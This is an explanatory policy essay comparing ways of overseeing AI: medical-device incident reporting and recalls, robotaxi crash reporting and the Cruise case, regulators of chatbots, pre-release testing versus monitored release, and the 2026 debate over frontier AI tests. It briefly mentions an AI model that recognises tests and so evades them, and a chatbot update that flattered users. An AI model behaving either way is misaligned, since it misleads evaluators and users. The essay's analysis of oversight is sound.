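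The FDA's main source of information on problems with medical devices is a database called MAUDE, which collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report these events, and hospitals have narrower reporting duties. The reporting form suits a pump that stops or an implant that cracks, because there is a faulty object, a date and usually a patient who noticed. An AI program can get worse without producing any of these. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that replaces its MRI scanners with stronger ones. The new images differ from those the program was trained on, a change called dataset shift, and the program becomes less accurate even though nothing has broken.

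Suppose a hospital uses a program to check brain scans for bleeding, and 50 patients a month have it. The program catches 95 per cent of these cases until the hospital changes its scanner, and 88 per cent afterwards. It now misses six patients a month instead of two or three. Radiologists catch most of these, and each remaining miss looks like the kind of mistake the program always made, so no one has a malfunction to report.

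A hospital that counted misses would easily notice the decline. Over three months it would expect between seven and eight misses at the old rate and would see about 18. The probability of that many by chance is less than one in 1,000. To count misses, the hospital has to record both the program's conclusion and the patient's actual condition, including for patients the program cleared. MAUDE doesn't have these numbers, because it contains reports of bad events but no count of how often people used the device.

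*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* suggests either adding AI-relevant information to MAUDE reports or replacing the reports with a different kind of supervision. The second option seems better for catching gradual decline in performance, since even a longer report depends on someone noticing an event. The FDA moved some way towards it in 2025 with draft guidance saying that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release (*From Bench to Bedside*). However, draft guidance isn't binding, and some products never enter the regulatory system. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis score without FDA authorisation, for example.

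### Recalls and earlier testing

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8 per cent. Half of those recalls came within 1.2 years of authorisation. A recall in the United States often means correcting the product, such as with a software update, rather than removing it from sale.

Devices with a reported clinical performance study were recalled less often. Such studies were available for 505 of the 903 devices but for only 13 of the 43 recalled ones, which gives a recall rate of 2.6 per cent for devices with a reported study and 7.5 per cent for the rest. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) also linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation, in a slightly larger set of devices. A third study,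 *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall.

These studies overlap heavily in the devices they cover, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. They also can't show that testing prevented recalls. A careful manufacturer may run clinical studies and also write better software. Devices without a reported study may be older and so have had more time to be recalled. Some may also have been studied without the study appearing in the FDA's public summary. Still, more clinical testing before sale is a reasonable response to a threefold difference.

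A recall rate can be low because faults go unnoticed. A manufacturer that checks its product every week will find more faults than one that waits for complaints, and people have fewer chances to notice faults in a device that few hospitals use. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may just have more customers, and we can't tell which without figures on use.

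Software updates also need attention. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* lists software design and software changes among the notable causes of recalls. A device that passed a clinical study can therefore develop a fault in a later version that was never tested on patients.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis have the best reporting of the systems considered here. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Under the version issued in June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone dies or an airbag inflates. It must report lesser crashes monthly if they cause more than $1,000 of damage. Companies must report these crashes whether or not their software was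 at fault.

The federal order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, but California collects mileage from robotaxi operators, and Waymo, which runs the largest US service, publishes its own. People can therefore calculate a crash rate for robotaxis, but they can't calculate a comparable incident rate for AI medical devices or chatbots.

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with 90 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Its employees did the analysis. In an earlier peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, they estimated an 85 per cent reduction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. The comparison requires some judgement, because people often don't report minor crashes and robotaxis avoid some roads.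 But serious injuries are hard to hide, and adjusting for these problems is unlikely to account for a difference this large.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. US drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about 1.5 in 127 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would still have a 22 per cent chance of going that far without a death. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than average, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's results also don't apply to its competitors. When Tesla reported robotaxi crashes in 2025, it had the regulator withhold the descriptions of what had happened, so outsiders could count the crashes but learn little about their causes.

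Data from deployed systems have led to recalls. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they had been hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. At least 16 such collisions had occurred since 2022, and none injured anyone. Each collision alone would have seemed unimportant, but a regulator with all the reports could see a pattern.

Crash reports were much less useful for Waymo's next big problem. In autumn 2025 its cars illegally drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. No child was hurt, and there were no crashes to report. The evidence came largely from a school district in Austin, Texas, whose bus cameras recorded about 20 violations. Waymo recalled around 3,000 cars that December to correct their software, although the district reported that some violations had happened after an earlier update. The regulator was lucky that the district had cameras, because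 a rule that requires reports only after damage misses dangerous behavior that happens to cause none, on the road as in a hospital.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Mandatory reports help only if they are truthful. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, seriously injuring her.

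Cruise told the federal regulator about the crash but left the dragging out of its first reports. When staff met California's motor vehicle department the next day, they played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. The department later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew what had happened. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive. It also noted that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but had trouble playing it in some meetings.

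California's department learned about the dragging from another government agency, demanded the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for its incomplete reports and a $500,000 fine after admitting it had submitted a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

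Losing its permits mattered more to Cruise than the fines, which were trivial for a company of its size. The threat of losing permits probably does more than any fine to keep other operators honest. The case also shows the value of records that a company can't easily rewrite. Cruise's cars recorded video, so the department could settle the matter once it knew what to ask for. It's much harder to discover how a hiring program rated an applicant two years ago if nobody saved the score.

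### Regulators of general-purpose AI

The regulators of chatbots and the models behind them have considerable powers but few staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, and the European Commission initially set aside about €46.5 million for it. Some employees promote AI research and the use of AI in industry, so fewer supervise models. OpenAI failed to file a required incident report in May, before the Office gained its enforcement powers, so the next such case will be a better test of whether the Office uses them.

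National authorities are smaller still. The Dutch privacy regulator, which ruled against the benefits service's risk model, has a team that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The government planned to give the team €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. The regulator can demand records, ban the use of personal data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The €6.9 billion spent on repairing the childcare benefits affair is about 1,900 times the team's planned budget for 2026. A larger team might not have prevented the affair, but preventing even a tiny part of it would have justified the expense.

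The United States has no comparable AI regulator, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using consumer law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

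A subpoena can reach documents that no reporting law covers, such as a company's internal discussion of a fault that never caused a serious incident. The FTC can then act if the company's practices were deceptive, such as exaggerating its safeguards, or unfairly caused consumers substantial harm. But the FTC has to suspect something before it knows what to ask for. It usually can't fine a company for first violating the general ban on such practices, only for breaking a later order. A company that promises little about safety is also harder to accuse of deception. The investigation could still reveal much about how these companies handle incidents, if the FTC publishes what it finds.

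### What public bodies need besides a sound model

Public bodies that use AI often lack the means to oversee it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) examines two projects in a large national school system. One program estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, to find those who might need help. The other looked for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. Both worked well enough in development to justify wider use, but neither had got beyond a limited pilot.

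Accuracy tests would not have revealed the issues that came up in the photograph and speech programs. The photograph project collected data and produced an early model within two months, but getting approval and access at more schools took over six months longer, and the school calendar limited when staff could collect data. The program was also of little use in a school with nowhere to send the children it identified. For the speech program, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, rules to prevent stigma, and a plan for what would happen when managers changed.

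Legara and colleagues propose that an institution check five things before it introduces a particular system:

- someone has the authority to approve or stop it, and it fits the staff's routine
- the institution can legally and practically get the data it needs
- qualified people are available to review and overrule the output
- there is money for maintenance after the pilot ends
- the rules on privacy, consent and appeals are clear

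They deliberately don't turn these into a score. A lack of legal permission to share data should stop a project, but a shortage of trained staff may only mean keeping it small.

The evidence is weak because it comes from two projects described by people close to them, and Legara and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the list. They also have no successful projects for comparison, so they can't show that meeting the five conditions makes success more likely. Delay isn't always a failure. One of the projects was delayed partly because its training data came from too few kinds of school, which was a good reason to wait.

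The list works well for regulators too. New York's department had legal authority over hiring software, but it had no data on which employers used the software, too little expertise and no new money. If the city council had asked these five questions in 2021, it could have predicted much of what the Comptroller found four years later.

### What the stronger systems have in common

| System | Duty to report | Known amount of use | Access to records | Power to stop |
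|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring law | Yearly audit, if the employer decides the law applies | No | Yes, but seldom used | Not for a biased result |
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | No | Yes | Yes |
| US robotaxis | Most crashes | Yes, for some operators | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| FTC | None | No | By subpoena | Through orders |

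Robotaxis are the only systems here with all four features and the only ones for which the public has a credible rate of harm. Data on how much a system is used is the rarest of the four and probably the cheapest to add. The FDA has strong powers and decades of reports, but it can't tell whether one AI device fails more often than another, because it doesn't know how many patients each has been used on.

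Access to records matters most when a report is false or missing. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that outside researchers can usually only try inputs and see the outputs, while regulators may see documents and logs, and a company's own teams can see everything. The students who investigated New York's employers couldn't test the software. They could only search websites, and more searching would not have explained why most of those websites had no audit.

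These systems differ partly because of what they regulate. A crash is easy to recognise, usually has witnesses and involves a car whose operator is known. An applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects gets the same email as any other rejected applicant. Only a few companies run robotaxis, whereas thousands of employers may use hiring software. Copying the crash-reporting order into employment law would therefore not produce equally good data.

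New York could still fix its largest problem with a small change. It could require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement of which hiring software it uses and how many applicants the software assessed, even if it uses none. The city would then have its first count of how widely the software is used, and an employer of that size that filed nothing would clearly be breaking the law.

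## Arguments for approval before release and for release with monitoring

Incident reports and audits usually begin after people have started using a system, and sometimes after it has hurt them. A government could instead make developers show that a system is safe before anyone uses it, as it does with medicines. Choosing between these approaches was difficult before AI too. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. When motor cars were new, for example, a British royal commission worried most about the dust they raised from untarred roads. Once the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

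Collingridge's dilemma overlaps with the evidence dilemma but includes a further problem: a government that waits for better evidence may have less power to act on it. People can come to depend on AI within months. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. METR had trouble with its second trial of programmers because many no longer wanted to work without AI.

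Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and introducing them in small steps. A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is fairly easy to correct. OpenAI needed only about a day to undo the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT overly flattering. A model that anyone can download is hard to correct because its developer can't recall the copies.

### The case for testing first

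Governments began to require drug tests after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing its safety, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. From 1938 US drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because a reviewer at the FDA, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better evidence. In 1962 Congress also required drug makers to show that their drugs work.

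This history suggests that a developer's confidence is a poor substitute for a test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although a company believed in each of them enough to pay for the trials. AI developers can be just as wrong. OpenAI thought the update that made its model flatter users was an improvement. Models that did very well on medical scenarios when tested alone did not help the people who consulted them.

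Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He accepts Collingridge's point about early ignorance, and thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only disclosure rules at the time. Amodei now considers the dangers clear enough to justify binding tests, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

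The comparison with drugs is limited because an AI product changes with each update and its results depend on the staff around it, while a pill has the same ingredients in every hospital. A regulator can also approve a product on weak evidence, as the FDA has done with most AI devices. The comparison works best for a product with one purpose, such as a sepsis score, because a tester knows what counts as success.

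Another argument for testing first is that it is wrong to expose people to an untested system without their consent, even if the gains to everyone else are larger than the harm. Someone who takes an experimental drug in a trial has agreed to it and can leave. The families that the Dutch benefits service scored did not consent, and neither did the women whose photographs Grok altered.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that introducing any new technology is an experiment on society, because some effects appear only in use. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and someone should monitor the results and be willing to stop. The people affected should know about the experiment, have a say in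 it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and vulnerable people should get extra protection.

The Dutch risk model would not meet most of these conditions. Applicants did not know how it selected them, and the service was very slow to check the results. OpenAI was more willing to stop in the case of its April update, but ChatGPT's users had no say in the update.

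Van de Poel's argument supports drug-style approval less than it may seem to. He doubts that anyone can predict all the effects of a technology, so his conditions allow a gradual, monitored and reversible release. He also doesn't require every individual's consent, since one person could then block a technology that affects a whole city. Approval by a legitimate body partly replaces individual consent.

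### The case for releasing and learning

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people and governments time to adapt, whereas a laboratory that worked in secret for years would eventually surprise everyone with a much more powerful one. It also argued that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn before release.

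OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, a 2020 language model it has since replaced, supports the argument for release with monitoring. The company had worried a great deal about political disinformation. In 2022 it reported that the misuses it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Tests designed to detect political disinformation could have missed both.

But a developer that releases a product learns only what it looks for. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, but took years to publish any estimate of how many users showed signs of severe distress. OpenAI also earns money from early release, which is a reason to check its argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

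In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton University computer scientists with no product to sell, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because organisations adapt slowly. If AI spreads at a similar speed, governments will have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model alone can't be safe or unsafe. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a spam filter may be a better defence than a test of the model. They favour helping society withstand and recover from failures (resilience) over strict limits on who may build AI. This is compatible with strict rules in areas such as medicine, where errors can be fatal.

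Events since then give the argument mixed support. AI has led programmers to write much more code, but app use has not risen to match, which fits the idea that organisations are a bottleneck. However, about a billion people started using chatbots within four years, and AI may be accelerating its own development. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Slow adoption in offices gives regulators little extra time to deal with a model that can attack computer networks on the day it is released.

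The other main argument for early release is that delay also hurts people. Amodei wants tests for AI models but complains in the same essay that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through US and European regulation. The victims of such a delay are hard to identify, so few people will blame a regulator for a patient who died waiting for a good drug, while a regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect an inquiry.

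In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. However, their comparison assumes that someone already knows the cars are 10 per cent safer. Proving such a small improvement can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so a government may have to allow the cars before it has the proof.

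### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation can show what the disagreement depends on. It is an illustration with invented numbers, which could be in millions of pounds. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a new system is harmful, and a chance *q* that tests would reveal this. Without tests, a harmful system does harm *h* each month for *L* months until someone detects it, and withdrawing it costs *w*. Testing prevents that loss when the system is harmful and the tests catch it, so on average it saves p·q·(h·L + w). But it takes *T* months, during which the public goes without a monthly benefit *b*. Testing first is better when

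p·q·(h·L + w) > b·T

If p is 0.1, q is 0.5, h is 20, w is 30, b is 2 and T is 3, the loss from delay is always 6, and the best choice depends on how quickly someone would detect the harm.

| Months until detection (L) | Loss that testing prevents | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 6 | Release |
| 4.5 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 6 | 7.5 | 6 | Test first |
| 38 | 39.5 | 6 | Test first |

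Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for early release. This is a reason to treat robotaxis, whose operators must report serious crashes within days, differently from hiring software, which can reject people unfairly for years. It also means that companies wanting to release quickly should welcome strong reporting rules.

L should be the time until the harm stops, because detecting an error isn't enough if nobody acts on it. Recipients and journalists exposed Robodebt's errors within about three months of its full launch, but the government kept using the method for 38 months. Release is the better choice in the model if L is 3, but testing first is much better if L is 38.

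Small changes in the other numbers also matter. At six months, testing is better only if it catches more than 40 per cent of harmful systems, and a model that recognises tests could easily reduce the share caught to less than that. Testing is also better only if p is above 8 per cent. Nobody can tell a risk of 7 per cent from one of 10 per cent for a new kind of system, so people who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about whether to test. At one month, even a perfect test would not be worth the wait.

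### What the model omits

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A benefit of £2 million a month could be 20p for each of ten million users, while harm of £20 million a month could be £10,000 for each of 2,000 benefit claimants. A regulator may reasonably give more weight to the claimants' losses, especially since they can't avoid the system. If it gives harm five times the weight, testing comes out better even at one month, by 6.5 to 6.

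The model also lets a large enough benefit offset any harm. This is roughly right for a wrongly collected debt that the government refunds with interest, but a death can't be undone, nor can the release of a downloadable AI model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. For such harms, a regulator could set a maximum acceptable risk and refuse any release above it, whatever the benefits. It is hard to show that the risk is below the limit, because a few thousand trials without a failure provide little evidence about very rare events.

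Two further omissions make testing look better than it is. Tests wrongly reject some good systems, and developers learn from early use how to build the next one. Another omission makes testing look worse, because developers may take more care if they know someone will test their work, which would lower p.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a system to a few people first. Using the same invented numbers, suppose 5 per cent of users get the system for three months. The other 95 per cent lose benefits worth 5.7. If the system is harmful, it does harm worth up to 3 in that time, or 0.3 after allowing for the 10 per cent chance that it is harmful. The total loss is 6, the same as for three months of testing without users. Staged release is then the better choice if it would catch more than half of harmful systems, ignoring the small loss from withdrawing a system that few people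 use. It may well catch that many when the faults are common, but it is less likely to when they are rare, because 5 per cent of users produce only 5 per cent of the evidence.

The choice of early users also matters. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had access to similar hacking abilities. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Staging a release this way protects the public even if the first users report nothing. It would not work for an AI tutor or mental health chatbot, because skilled security staff are very different from the children or patients who would later use those products.

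Drug regulators also use conditional approval. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, after protests by people with HIV, who were dying while they waited for treatments. It allows a drug on to the market on early evidence if the maker agrees to run further trials. But withdrawing approval can be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on these terms. Results reported in 2019 from a larger trial indicated that it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. An AI regulator that uses conditional approval should therefore set a date on which permission ends unless the developer produces the required evidence.

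### Supervised live testing

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) started a programme called AI Live Testing in 2025. Firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system on customers or in markets can discuss with the FCA how to test it, what to measure and when to step in. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first to join. The FCA doesn't certify the systems, and firms must still follow its ordinary rules.

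Such help could be valuable because the rules for AI in finance often set clear principles but are vague about how to apply them. Nassr and Mueller (2026), in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, write that many firms and supervisors struggle to say how a "human in the loop" should work, or how unequal a model's results can be before they count as unfair. Regulators also have little data on which firms use AI. A bank that tests a loan system under supervision gets an early opinion on these questions, and the regulator sees live cases it would otherwise learn about only after complaints.

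To show that the programme catches faults, the FCA would have to publish how many systems it tested, what went wrong and how many firms changed or abandoned their plans. The participation of large banks is not evidence of this. Participation is also voluntary, so the firms with the most to hide can stay away. A regulator that has spent months helping a bank design a test may also find it awkward to punish the bank if the system later fails.

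The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, in 2024. Its pilot tested each application in three ways: scripted tests of the model, red-teaming, and field tests in which people used the application much as they normally would. NIST deliberately chose harmless scenarios. In one, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, and in others it planned meals or gave travel information.

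The television task is a proxy for protecting sensitive information, since a chatbot that can't keep a plot secret may not protect confidential records either. ARIA's main contribution so far is a method for comparing the three kinds of result. The pilot tested NIST's measurements and did not certify any product. A regulator would still need to repeat it on higher-stakes tasks, because someone with chest pain behaves differently from someone asking about a television series.

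### The dispute of 2026

The argument over testing became political in the second half of 2026. In the June essay, Amodei proposed compulsory outside tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. Either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects could run them. The government could block a model that failed, but only over these four risks.

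None of the four covers bad medical advice, flattery or discrimination, so a chatbot could pass every test and still cause most of the kinds of harm AI systems have caused so far. But the narrow scope has an advantage, because a government that could block a model for any reason might use that power against companies it disliked. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a general pause as impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian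 states might get ahead.

The best-known part of the plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. It would not apply to public release. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes to pressure to keep up with rivals. This is some evidence for Amodei's view that only a law can make every company comply, since even the plan's author doesn't follow it alone. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It did not say how many were serious, but a delay is more useful when staff have work to do during it.

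David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him arguing that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models can't. The arithmetic is right, since a $5 million assessment would be 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and half for one that takes in $10 million.

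A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small models, which answers much of this objection. But safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A single threshold probably can't both protect small companies and cover every dangerous model. Lawmakers also can't use the charge of self-interest to judge whether the tests would work. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes the sensible position that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

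*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies in September to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. He wanted product liability and market pressure to discipline them instead of an approval process. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears about AI were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

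Liability is attractive because it covers harms that no tester predicted and costs careful companies little. The EU will soon test this approach. From 9 December 2026, its new rules will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks wants, but the EU has kept the AI Act as well. Claimants will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, though courts can presume this in some technically difficult cases. The rules also don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help someone like a Robodebt victim who had lost only money. A bankrupt company may also be unable to pay.

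Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, took a position between the two in an article on 30 September. He called rigorous testing "a sensible starting point" and thought that formal regulation might follow later but was the wrong place to begin (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). The tests would take place before and after deployment. Bailey also wants an agreed way for regulators to test self-improving models and intervene in them (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). Harding (2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*) describes him as putting understanding and control first.

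This order makes sense if regulators don't yet know what to require, because early tests could show them. It is weaker on enforcement, because a developer can refuse to hand over a model, or release it despite a bad result, unless a law gives someone the power to stop it. AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House the day before Bailey's article appeared, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. Governments could follow Bailey's advice and still pass a short law now that requires developers to provide access for tests and to suspend a model that fails them. Detailed standards could wait until there are some test results.
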